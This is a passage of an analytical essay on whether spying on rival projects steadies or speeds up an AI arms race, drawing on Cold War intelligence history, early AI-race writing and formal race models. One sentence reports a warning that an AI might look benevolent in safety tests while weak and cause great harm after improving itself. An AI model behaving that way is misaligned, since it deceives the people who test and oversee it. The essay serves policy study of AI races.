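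In 2000, Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, wrote that American double agents had falsely told the Soviet Union that the United States was continuing a secret biological weapons programme after 1969, and that this contributed to the expansion of the Soviet programme. The claim remains disputed. The Soviet military already had a programme and ambitions for it, and Soviet biologists were lobbying for money to apply the new genetic techniques, so the expansion might have happened without the false reports. The essential American and Soviet files are still closed.

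Even if the effect was small, these operations expose a weakness in the case for spying. Deceivers have to tell the truth most of the time, so a source who has been right for years is the best channel for a lie. *Soviet Strategic Deception 1955-1981* quotes the memoirs of Ladislav Bittman, a former Czechoslovak intelligence officer, who explained that deceivers gain an enemy's confidence with a good deal of plausible information that it can verify, then add the false part. In 1963 the Czechoslovak general staff began a long-running operation of this kind to mislead NATO about the strength of the Czechoslovak army.

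Double agents who exaggerate their country's strength may deter an attack, but in a race they give the rival a reason to speed up. Spying can calm a race only if the country being watched lets some of the truth out, and its intelligence services may have orders to deceive the spies instead.

### Which conditions held

The cases differ mainly in whether the information was accurate, whether it came before the important decisions, and whether the people making them believed it and wanted to hold back.

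| Case | Was the information right? | Was it in time? | Did decision-makers believe it? | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties of 1972 | Yes for launchers, poor for multiple warheads | Yes | Largely | Limited launchers and added warheads |
| Missile gap | Yes, from September 1961 | Partly, since building had begun | Yes | The United States built over a thousand more missiles |
| German bomb | Only from late 1944 | No | Yes | Finished and used the bomb |
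| Sputnik | Yes | Yes | Officials did, the public did not | Spent heavily on space and research, less on weapons |
| War scare of 1983 | Mixed | Yes, if Rupp's account is true | Uncertain | Neither side attacked, and both kept building |
| Biological weapons | No, on both sides | No | Soviet officials disbelieved a true renunciation | The Soviet programme grew |

The 1972 treaties are the strongest evidence that watching the enemy can calm an arms race, but unlike in the other cases, both governments had already decided that they wanted limits. Satellites let them act on that decision. With the Manhattan Project and the American missiles of the 1960s, leaders had other reasons to build, so accurate intelligence about the enemy removed only one of their motives. Biological weapons show how badly things can go when neither side can see what the other is doing, although better detection might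 have exposed the Soviet violation sooner without stopping it.

These six cases don't show how often watching a rival leads to restraint. There are too few of them, and they are well known because something dramatic happened in them. Any intelligence report that quietly persuaded a minister to cancel or build an obscure weapon is probably still in a closed archive.

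## What did early writers on AI say about watching rival projects?

Early writers on AI races, from roughly 2009 to 2018, used the nuclear arms race as their main model. They knew that satellites and inspectors had helped make treaties possible, but several doubted that anything similar would work for software. When they discussed watching rivals, they wrote mostly about verification and much less about reassurance.

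None of these writers recommended spying as a way to make AI development safer. Some stated part of the argument for it, and others supplied premises from which a reader could work it out.

### Lie detectors and inspectors who forget

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) addressed a dispute about regulation. Several authors had called for rules to slow the development of generally intelligent software, because an intelligence explosion might happen too fast for people to supervise. Their opponents replied that competition between countries would defeat any such rules, and some cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman set out to explain how controlling such software differs from controlling nuclear weapons.

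The abstract of Shulman's 2009 paper does not mention surveillance, lie detection or treaty compliance. According to a comment posted under *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013), the paper suggested lie detection and other advanced forms of transparency. The commenter adds that governments might not tolerate these methods, whatever the stakes. According to other summaries, the paper also suggested that early AI systems could search the results of mass surveillance and wiretapping for signs of a forbidden project, and that the danger might be great enough to make leaders cooperate more than they usually do. If these summaries are right, Shulman made a case for verification, but they don't mention an argument about reassurance.

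Lie detection could reveal a rival's intentions, which satellites can't show. Robert McNamara complained in 1967 that American planners had not known what Soviet leaders intended to build. With a reliable test, a government could ask the people who knew and check whether they were telling the truth. But those people would have to sit for the test, so the method suits inspectors with permission better than spies. When nearly everyone tested is innocent, it also produces too many false alarms to reassure a treaty partner. In a hypothetical example the US National Research Council gave in 2003, ten of 10,000 employees were spies, and a polygraph set to catch eight of them would also fail about 1,600 innocent people.

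A year later, Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) described inspectors who would find it very hard to steal secrets. A whole brain emulation is a software model that reliably mimics a particular human brain. Anyone with the hardware could copy such a model, so a government might staff its offices with thousands of copies of one loyal person. Shulman called a group of related copies a superorganism if its members were ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

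Suppose two governments of this kind distrust each other and want a treaty to restrict dangerous technology. Each contributes copies of its own loyal emulation to a joint inspection team. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering, and every member can examine what the team sees and hears. The inspectors observe and test everyone in both countries, and each can raise the alarm independently. Their messages must be public and short enough to leave no room for hidden codes. The program regularly returns the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so they forget what they have seen. Each government can then let the team in without fearing that the other will use the inspections to plan an attack, except to punish a violation.

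This is an explicit argument for verification, and it deals with the transparency-security trade-off by limiting what information inspectors can take home. Shulman also explained why the two governments would want such a treaty. In a fiercely competitive economy, emulations that fell behind might no longer earn enough to pay for their own hardware, so they would adopt risky alterations to their own software, even ones that might drive them insane or change their values. A treaty that each side could check would let both stop making such alterations.

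The scheme depends entirely on consent, and on technology that nobody has. The inspection would also have to be continuous. Shulman cited growth models in which an economy of emulations doubles every few weeks. If it doubled every three weeks, a government that cheated for twelve weeks before anyone noticed could expand its economy sixteenfold. If one inspector falsely reported a violation, the others could contradict it, since they all have the same evidence, but outsiders would still have to decide which copies to believe. Shulman acknowledged that a state able to enforce a treaty by assigning an incorruptible observer to every resident could also use those observers to create a permanent totalitarian government.

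### Why agreement on AI would be valuable and hard to check

Shulman and Armstrong used the history of nuclear testing to judge how long a leading state might have advanced AI to itself. The first five nuclear powers held their first tests in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. With similar gaps in AI, the leader would be the only state with the technology for years, and a few months might be enough to disarm everyone else. They did not expect drones and similar weapons to give a leader this power, because a state slightly behind in drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

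Early writers on AI said a state might push ahead because it distrusts its rivals with complete power or because it wants that power for itself. Spying could reduce only the distrust. A government that learns its rivals are years behind has less to fear from them, but if it wants to dominate them, it also learns that it can.

Nuclear history is a poor guide to how leaders would treat the risk of an AI accident. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but their informal calculations suggested this was extremely improbable. No leader had to decide whether a decisive weapon was worth a serious chance of killing everyone. Shulman and Armstrong also warned that an AI might appear benevolent during safety tests, while it was weak, and do great harm after improving itself. A rival's excellent test results, obtained by spying, may therefore be falsely reassuring,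 but a report that the rival is two years behind would not depend on those tests.

They concluded that states have more to gain from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the nuclear powers protect their allies, so the world can tolerate one more nuclear state. But a single state that builds AI capable of an intelligence explosion endangers all the others, through an accident or conquest.

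They thought an outright ban was politically hopeless without strong evidence of very high near-term risk, because each advance in AI also brings large economic and humanitarian benefits. They had more hope for an agreement to develop AI carefully and share what it produced, but someone would have to check that countries complied. They thought this would be harder than monitoring a nuclear programme, which needs rare materials and large specialised equipment, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Checking would take "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and machines throughout every participating country, and a state that evaded the monitors might become too powerful for the others to punish.

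They thought that early AI systems might make these problems easier. If such systems gave some states a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those states could enforce safety rules on everyone else and "go slow" from then on. The enforcers would watch the other states, which could not effectively watch them back. The chance to become an enforcer would give states another reason to race.

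Shulman and Armstrong mentioned espionage only once, as one reason the Soviet Union caught up so quickly. They contrasted the Soviet Union with Britain, which had formally taken part in the Manhattan Project before testing its own bomb in 1952. Both examples concern the spread of techniques. They did not ask whether Soviet spies made Moscow feel safer, or whether American spies could have done the same for Washington.

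Their analysis implies that better monitoring would help, since they counted poor monitoring among the obstacles to agreement. It is compatible with covert monitoring, though they did not propose it. They also described a mathematical model in which the danger depends on the number of competitors, luck, how much speed a team gains by taking risks, and how strongly each team wants to be first. That list omits what the competitors know about one another, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman included in the version they later published.

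In *Singularity Rising* (2012), the economist James Miller suggested that a country losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike to stop the leader, even if retaliation would kill most of its own people. Accurate intelligence would make that attack more likely if it showed that the leader was about to win. But Miller also thought that most countries would break a treaty on AI if they could do so undetected, and good intelligence would make cheating harder to hide. Spying might therefore help preserve a treaty signed early in a race but be extremely dangerous near its end.

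### Weak verification as a reason to arm

In 1997, before any of these papers appeared, the physicist Mark Gubrud wrote about AI and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the molecular scale) and urged countries to give up some sovereignty so that others could inspect them intrusively. Tomasik, who wrote about ways to avoid an AI arms race, quoted Gubrud with approval and listed better verification among the measures that might help.

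Tomasik's reason was that if you have not checked well enough, "the other side might be arming while you're not." Poor information therefore leads states to arm, which is half of the argument that spying stabilizes a race. The other half, that good information would lead them to stop, follows only if fear is their main reason for arming. Tomasik did not claim that it always is, and also recommended trade, stronger international institutions and less nationalism. If neither Americans nor Chinese people cared which government won, the race would have no point, however little each side knew about the other.

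Tomasik also mentioned that scholars sometimes model arms races as repeated prisoner's dilemmas with imperfect information. In a simple example, two states each copy what the other did last year, and both start with restraint. Then one state's spies wrongly report that the other is building a secret AI project, so it starts one too. The next year the other state retaliates, while the first returns to restraint because it saw no project the year before. The two then take turns racing until another mistake changes the pattern. Because one false report can start this cycle, states that rely on spying also need to sometimes overlook a single year in which the other appears to race.

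Another passage comes close to the argument about warning. Tomasik expected that governments would be more likely to cooperate if they thought about advanced AI decades ahead, because they would have time to negotiate before losing much ground, and more likely to panic if they found out late. But a government warned about the technology in general still would not know whether a particular rival was about to surprise it.

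Tomasik reasoned that a country would lose little by waiting, because most AI research appeared to be public. He did not say whether this was because the country could see how far others had got or because it could copy their published methods. Only the first explanation would support the case for watching rivals. Copying would limit what the waiting country lost, but it would also shorten the leader's lead. The leading companies have since stopped publishing many of their methods.

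The essay also gives an example of the fear that reassurance is supposed to relieve. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether the United States might prevent the creation of advanced AI because of its risks. They thought it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. The strength of that reason depends on how close the foreign power is, which intelligence services could try to find out. Tomasik instead used the story to argue that talking about an AI arms race might start one. Spying raises the same worry, because a government that assigns hundreds of analysts to foreign AI laboratories shows anyone who notices that it takes the race seriously.

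Tomasik discussed the sceptics at length. The political scientist Ted Greenwood wrote in 1986 that no arms control agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and was able to develop. The lawyer John McGinnis argued in 2010 that international institutions could not verify a ban on AI weapons. Greenwood's claim fits the treaties of 1972, which limited launchers but not warheads. An agreement on AI might similarly limit the size of projects without stopping research.

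A reader commenting on the essay went further than McGinnis, objecting that surveillance would have to stop even the most powerful governments from secretly developing something that might eventually need only a few programmers in a few rooms. The respondent conceded that this was a real problem. Both assumed that surveillance was meant to prevent every secret project, which is its hardest possible task. A leader that only wants to know whether it has time for another six months of tests needs to find its strongest rivals, and today those rivals use very large data centres.

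Tomasik's essay also discusses governments watching their own citizens. Tomasik expected the American military to take over private AI projects eventually, and thought that better surveillance would make it harder for developers to hide. Bringing a dozen private developers under one government might make it easier to negotiate with other countries, but it could also alarm those countries.

### Bostrom on intelligence agencies and openness

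In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone expected a breakthrough soon. He wrote that once respected scientists commonly believed superintelligence might be near, the agencies would probably start monitoring the people working on it. A government could then quickly nationalize any project that made enough progress.

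Bostrom thought keeping track of the leading project would be much easier than preventing all unauthorized work, since it might be enough to watch the few projects with the most resources. Most of the capable researchers would also be easy to identify from their papers, conference talks, degrees and contacts. A project that was secret from the start would be harder to find, because it could be disguised as ordinary software development and only an expert who studied its code could tell the difference. Agencies have few such experts, so they could investigate only a small number of suspects this thoroughly. Bostrom noted that reliable lie detection would make the work much easier.

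All this shows that spying on AI projects might be feasible, but Bostrom did not present it as a way to steady a race. Nationalization could well make a race more intense. Suppose Alder and Birch are private companies in different countries, and Alder's government takes over Alder after learning how much progress it has made. Birch's government soon notices that Alder's senior staff have moved to a military base and stopped answering email. Birch's government may have cared little about a race between two companies, but now it has reason to fear a foreign weapons programme and take over Birch.

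In another chapter, Bostrom pointed out that a race does not need two contestants, because a single project will hurry if it wrongly believes that others are close behind. His example was the atomic bomb, which the Allies would probably have built more slowly if they had not thought that Germany might be close to having one. It follows that a project could slow down if it found out that it was alone. Bostrom did not say that somebody should therefore find out, but this chapter comes closer to implying the argument for reassurance than any other early text.

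The history of the German bomb program partly supports Bostrom. Fear of Germany helped start the Manhattan Project, but the project continued after the Allies learned that Germany was far behind.

Bostrom also argued that competing teams would be less safe because they would not share what they had learned about controlling AI. In a later revision of the essay, Tomasik replied that the teams would also not share what they had learned about making AI more capable. Secrecy might slow both safety research and dangerous research, and Tomasik could not tell which effect was larger. Stealing a rival's research notes raises the same problem, since the notes may contain both kinds of research.

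Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguished several kinds of openness, including openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Nearly everything else written about AI races at the time treated openness as one thing. Bostrom's list lets readers consider whether a developer should reveal how good its system is while keeping the code secret, a distinction close to the one between capability information and technique information.

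Bostrom's answers do not support watching rivals. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals would probably do good. But openness about source code, science and "possibly" capabilities could make the competition closer around the time advanced AI arrives, leaving the leader less able to adopt safety measures that delay its system or reduce its performance.

Publishing source code would clearly close the gap between rivals. The effect of revealing capabilities is less obvious, which may be why Bostrom added "possibly". An impressive result may attract investors to other teams, but it may also discourage a team that is hopelessly behind. Bostrom was writing about information that developers choose to publish, which reaches everyone at once. A spy's report goes to one government, so it would not attract investors to every laboratory in the world. The paper is compatible with the view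 that spying on capabilities is less harmful than publishing them, although Bostrom did not discuss that possibility.

### Dafoe's six conditions

Dafoe's 2018 research agenda contains the fullest early list of conditions that would make states more likely to cooperate on AI. Dafoe called the six conditions conjectures, and thought AI might do better than other fields on the first two but expected it to do worse on the last four. The right-hand column of this table adds what spying could contribute to each.

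| Condition for cooperation | Dafoe's view of AI in 2018 | What spying could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in agreement | Possible, if they come to fear an unrestricted race | Evidence that the rival's leaders also worry about accidents |
| They otherwise trust each other | China and the West got on fairly well compared with past rivals | Usually harm, if the target finds out |
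| They agree on what counts as compliance | Difficult | Very little, since negotiators have to settle this |
| Anyone can check compliance easily and quickly | Difficult, though new technical methods might help | Quick checks, but from secret evidence |
| A cheat could not do much damage | Difficult | Earlier notice, and so more time to respond |
| There is otherwise little to gain from cheating | Difficult | A higher chance of catching the cheat |

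Dafoe wanted compliance to be publicly verifiable as well as easy and quick to check. Evidence from spies is hard to verify publicly, because a government with a source inside a foreign laboratory cannot show the evidence to parliament, allies or the other side without endangering the source. Eisenhower had a similar difficulty with his U-2 photographs. Satellite evidence is easier to share now that private companies sell detailed pictures of almost anywhere.

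Later events have undermined the judgement about trust. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and relations over AI have mostly been tense since. Dafoe's conditions also affect one another. Two countries that trust each other less need better verification, but they are also more likely to treat each other's attempts at verification as hostile.

Dafoe considered four kinds of international body that could run the checks. The weakest would only write safety standards, so that everyone knew what compliance meant. A stronger one would also inspect, rule on violations and authorize states to impose sanctions, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does in part for nuclear material. A third could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would develop the dangerous technology on everyone's behalf and hold a monopoly on it. None of these bodies needs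 rivals to spy on each other, although Dafoe also recommended studying the efforts that led to the ABM Treaty of 1972, which relied on each side's own satellites to check compliance.

Dafoe comes closest to discussing reassurance when he lists, among the agenda's open questions, how confident a leader can be about its rivals' progress. Spying could help answer this, but he did not propose it or estimate how much difference a better answer would make.

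Dafoe's suggestion that leaders should perhaps limit the spread of their capabilities would make rival projects harder to watch. A laboratory that wants to protect its lead will stop publishing, search its visitors and keep its best systems for internal use. These measures make theft harder, but they also make it harder for rivals to tell how far the laboratory has got. If they assume the worst and speed up, the laboratory may have less time than it would have had without the secrecy.

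### The comparison that was missing

By 2018, nearly every part of the argument that spying can steady a race was in print. Shulman had described inspectors who could check a treaty without giving away secrets, and Tomasik had blamed arms buildups on weak verification. Bostrom had pointed out that a false belief is enough to start a race and had distinguished openness about capabilities from openness about methods. The argument that spying speeds up a race by helping laggards was older and better known. None of these writers asked whether the reassurance that spying provides outweighs the harm of shrinking the leader's lead.

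The comparison could be made in months of safety work. Alder needs six months of tests but plans to stop after two, because its managers think Birch is three months behind. If Birch is really twelve months behind and the two projects begin to spy on each other, Alder learns the truth, while Birch steals enough to catch up by four months. Alder's lead shrinks to eight months, but it now runs all six months of tests because its managers know they have time. If Birch had caught up by ten months instead, Alder's lead would be only two months, and it would probably test for less time than it had planned. If Alder's managers had known their real lead from the start, they would have gained nothing from spying to offset what Birch stole.

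Whether spying steadies a race therefore depends on how much projects overestimate the threat out of fear and how much their spies steal. None of the early writers estimated either. A 2021 essay on nuclear espionage discussed the comparison.

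## Does knowing a rival's progress make developers more careful?

In the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams are less careful when they know more about each other's capabilities, and even when they know more about their own. Later models give the opposite result for races in which luck matters more, or in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. The results differ mainly because the models start from different assumptions about what the teams believe and what they gain by racing.

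### The 2013 model

Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, because the other teams never finish.

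A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1, or full enmity, thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely. When *µ* is small, the teams have similar capabilities and a reckless team can easily overtake a more skilful one, but when *µ* is large, skill usually decides the race. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

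Suppose the two projects from earlier, Alder and Birch, can see each other's capabilities, and Alder leads by *d*. If Alder chooses safety *s*, Birch can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning would be worth about *s* − *d* to Birch, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting Alder win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to Birch. Birch therefore accepts defeat if *s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. Alder wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

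With full enmity, Alder's safety equals its lead. A lead of 0.3 gives a safety of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

Now suppose neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same level of safety, and each has an even chance of winning. If Alder cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to Alder, so this raises its expected payoff by *se*ε/*µ*. But in the half of cases where Alder would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/2*e*.

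With full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, each team therefore chooses a safety of 1/2 when it knows nothing. When both capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals its lead, which averages 1/3 when the capabilities are random numbers from 0 to 1. Making capabilities public thus lowers average safety from 1/2 to 1/3 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. The paper's general formulas give the same figures.

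### What a team learns about itself

Armstrong and colleagues also analysed a case in which each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety of *x*/2. A weak team takes large risks because it will probably lose anyway. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3.

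That is the same average as when both teams can see everything, so in this example all the extra danger comes from teams learning their own strength. Learning the rival's strength as well only moves the danger from races between weak teams to races between closely matched ones.

This matters for spying, because a spy tells a project about its rival, and the project already knows a good deal about itself. Armstrong and colleagues defended the case without any information by pointing out that in 2013 nobody knew how hard AI would be or which methods would work, so teams were in effect ignorant of their own capability. Companies today still don't know how much work remains, but they test their own systems constantly. For them, spying is closer to a move from private to public information. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

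| Enmity | Range of capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows only itself | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0 to 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Seeing the rival makes the race more dangerous in the second and third rows, where skill matters more. With private information, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, so both teams must be weak. With public information, the winner takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, which happens more often. In the last row, where enmity is lower, seeing the rival makes the race safer. A lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety there, and a middling team that can see it has such a lead no longer has to worry that its rival might be strong.

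According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know about each other. The last row contradicts this, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged the exception later in the paper. They suggested that teams might share more when enmity is low and skill matters little, and guard their knowledge more closely otherwise. They added that secrecy could make it harder to build trust. The paper therefore supports the case against espionage less strongly than its abstract suggests.

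### Frightened leaders and complacent ones

All three versions of the model assume that the teams' expectations are correct. A team that cannot see its rival still knows the true odds of facing a strong one, so no team panics over a rival that is barely in the race. Real governments don't know these odds. Albert Einstein later said he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, as quoted by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

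Under the 2013 formula, such a mistake can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose Alder leads by 0.6 and enmity is full, but Alder's managers believe their lead is only 0.1. They choose a safety level of 0.1 and win easily, but with a 90% risk of disaster. If they had an accurate report of their rival's progress, they would choose a safety level of 0.6 and the risk would fall to 40%.

A leader that always assumed its lead was 0.1 would run a risk of at least 90% in every race, while leaders who knew their actual lead would run an average risk of 67%. Even in the model that people cite as a warning against information, accurate spying lowers the average risk if leaders would otherwise assume a small enough lead.

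A leader that overestimates its lead becomes less careful when it learns the truth. Suppose Alder leads by 0.1 but believes it leads by 0.6, and has chosen a safety level of 0.6. If its spies discover how close Birch is, Alder cuts its safety level to 0.1.

Whether this makes the whole race more dangerous depends on what Birch believes. If Birch knew the true gap all along, it could have beaten the complacent Alder with a safety of just under 0.5, for a risk of about 50%. Alder's discovery raises that to 90%. But if Birch also thought it was 0.6 behind, it would have taken no precautions, as the trailing team does in the 2013 equilibrium with full enmity. It would then have unexpectedly beaten Alder, and disaster would have been certain. In that case, learning the truth lowers the risk from 100% to 90%.

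Spying on a rival's capabilities helps most when developers fear the rival is further ahead than it is. They could also make the opposite mistake and underestimate it. American intelligence did both within a single decade, first overestimating the Soviet missile force and then underestimating its growth.

### When a small lead does not decide the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. The 2018 blog post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* calls this rule a "cliff". A tiny cut in safety adds only a tiny risk, but it can turn certain defeat into certain victory. Each team therefore has a reason to keep undercutting the other on safety.

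Without the cliff, a team has to consider how much cutting safety work would improve its chance of winning. Suppose that enmity is full and Alder has a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance that its AI is safe if it does win. Its prospects are worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. Skipping some tests would lower the 80% to 72%. If this raised Alder's chance of winning to 52.5%, its prospects would be worth only 0.378, and it should keep the tests. If it raised the chance to 60%, they would be worth 0.432, and Alder would skip the tests.

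The post also considers a developer whose rival is much more careful. If Alder's enmity is 0.2, Birch's AI has a 90% chance of being safe and Alder's has a 60% chance, then a victory for Birch is worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, to Alder, while its own victory is worth only 0.60. Alder would rather lose than win at its present level of safety, so it has no reason to cut corners. A spy who found out how carefully Birch tests its systems could therefore calm Alder, even if the spy learned nothing about Birch's progress.

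Emery-Xu and colleagues rebuilt the 2013 model so that, of two competing states, the one with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. If Alder's score is higher by *k*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. With a score advantage of 0.1, Alder wins about 65% of the time if *m* is 6 and 88% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes the one in the 2013 model.

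One paper models three cases: states know nothing, know only their own capability, or know both their own and their rival's. According to the paper, the last case could describe a world in which espionage makes it impossible to keep secrets. In the model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close together give up a great deal of safety to get ahead.

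The balance depends on decisiveness, *m*. In the main example, enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44. States that know each other's capabilities run less risk than states that know only their own when *m* is below about 6, and more risk when it is above that. As in the 2013 model, states that know neither side's capabilities never run more risk than states that know only their own.

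Two closely matched states that can see each other's progress become much more careful as luck plays a larger part in deciding the winner. Once a small advantage no longer guarantees victory, neither gains much by cutting safety. A state that cannot see its rival's progress becomes careful more slowly, because it does not know whether the race is close, and if it is weak it still has reason to gamble.

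The harm from information above *m* = 6 may also be limited. For the values in this example, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% whether or not the states can see each other, so the two risks should converge again as *m* becomes very large.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* uses a similar formula for two countries that can race or accept a moratorium on superintelligence, and argues that self-interest could lead them to prefer the moratorium. In its model, a frontrunner with an advantage of 1 wins 98% of the time if technological uncertainty is 0.25, but only 56% of the time if uncertainty is 4. A lead is less likely to bring victory when uncertainty is high, which is also why Emery-Xu and colleagues found less risk in less decisive races.

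### Is an AI race decisive?

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as research matures, and give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could say how much an extra laboratory would speed up the work, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb. Spending then rose until the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American national income in 1944.

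If AI follows this path, spying would tend to calm a race in its early years and intensify it near the end. If the first project to reach an intelligence explosion could pull away within weeks, the final stage would be especially decisive. Developers might also disagree about how decisive the race is. A company that thinks a month's lead will determine the winner may cut its safety work even if its rivals think luck matters more.

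The historical evidence for the model is weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues give four examples of how laggards behave:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's nuclear programme, low risk | Missile race of the 1950s, high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race, high risk | Most states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, low risk |

The missile race doesn't fit as well as the table suggests, because the United States built most of its missiles after it learned that it was ahead. South Africa hid its weapons from the superpowers but wasn't racing them, so it is also a strange example of a close race. The states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty had many other reasons to do without nuclear weapons, including protection by allies and the threat of sanctions, so their restraint doesn't show that they gave up because they could see how far behind they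 were.

In a plain-language summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager noted instead that the leading AI laboratories regularly published results showing how capable their systems were, yet kept investing heavily in safety research. The 2013 model would not predict this of close rivals. This evidence is at least about AI, but it dates from when the commercial stakes were lower, and a laboratory can spend a lot on safety research and still rush its tests. The three researchers also warned readers not to rely too strongly on any single model, including their own.

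The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption too, by letting the loser's precautions count for part of the total. The risk rose in all three cases, because each state now bore only part of the consequences of its own carelessness and because losers tend to be the weaker and more reckless states. The relaxed assumption fits AI better, since a company that comes second usually releases its system anyway. It also makes the trailing team's behaviour more important. In the 2013 equilibrium, that team can abandon every precaution without hurting anyone, because it never builds anything.

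### Laggards who give up and laggards who gamble

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled a race in which a state that is behind can still cause a disaster. Two states gain knowledge of a technology over time, partly by luck, and pass through three levels. At the third level, a state understands the technology well enough to use it safely. Before then, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or (at the second level) deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster.

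As a simplified example of how a laggard might reason, suppose Birch is behind and will certainly lose if it waits. It values a victory at 0, a disaster at −1 and a defeat at −*e*, as in their model. If it deploys its unfinished system now, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 50% chance that the system fails harmlessly and Birch loses.

If enmity is 0.3, waiting is worth −0.3 to Birch. Deploying is worth −0.25, made up of −0.1 for the chance of disaster and −0.15 for the chance of failure, so Birch deploys. If enmity is 0.1, waiting is worth −0.1 and deploying is worth −0.15, so Birch waits. A weaker laggard may wait even when enmity is 0.3. If Birch had only a 5% chance of winning, with the same 10% risk of disaster, deploying would be worth about −0.36, which is worse than waiting.

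The full model has the same pattern. A laggard gives up if it is far behind or can accept its rival's victory. A capable laggard that badly wants to win takes the gamble, and the leader may respond by taking more risks too. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a foot race in which runners who are hopelessly behind accept defeat, while those a little closer may cheat by cutting corners. The volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also took more risks when they were behind.

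News of a rival's progress can therefore make a laggard more careful or less careful. If Birch thought it was level with Alder and then found it was slightly behind, it might rush out a dangerous system, but if it found it was years behind, it might stop. A leader that wanted its rival to see its progress would have to know how far behind the rival was.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a tie can be safer than a small gap. When enmity is high and even early versions of the technology work fairly well, the risk falls if the laggard catches up. Each state then has a fair chance of winning with a version it understands better, so it has less need to gamble on an early one. In the 2013 model, a tie between hostile teams is the worst case, because neither team can take precautions without falling behind, and disaster is certain. The main difference between the models is that states in the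 later one can wait until they know more, while teams in the 2013 model must choose once between speed and safety. To judge whether it is good for two projects to learn that they are level, we need to know whether waiting would make the technology safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues credit a 2021 version of this work with showing that a state which overestimates its rival may put too much into speed, and so take more risk than if it knew the truth. That finding would directly support spying, but in the 2022 version each state sees the other's level at the start of every period, so neither can overestimate the other. The calculation above for frightened leaders gives the same result, but it depends on the 2013 formula being right.

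Stafford and colleagues were cautious about a world without secrets. If openness brought two bitter rivals to the same level, they might take fewer risks than if one lagged a little behind. But openness could also make rivals that were hopelessly behind capable of competing, and a state with a temporary lead might hurry to use it before the others caught up. These effects come from the spread of information about techniques. A spy who reported only a rival's progress would change the laggard's beliefs without making it more capable.

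### When a report can stop a race

The models so far do not include agreements to hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, such an agreement can survive poor monitoring. But their payoffs make restraint especially attractive, so it is worth testing payoffs that favor restraint less.

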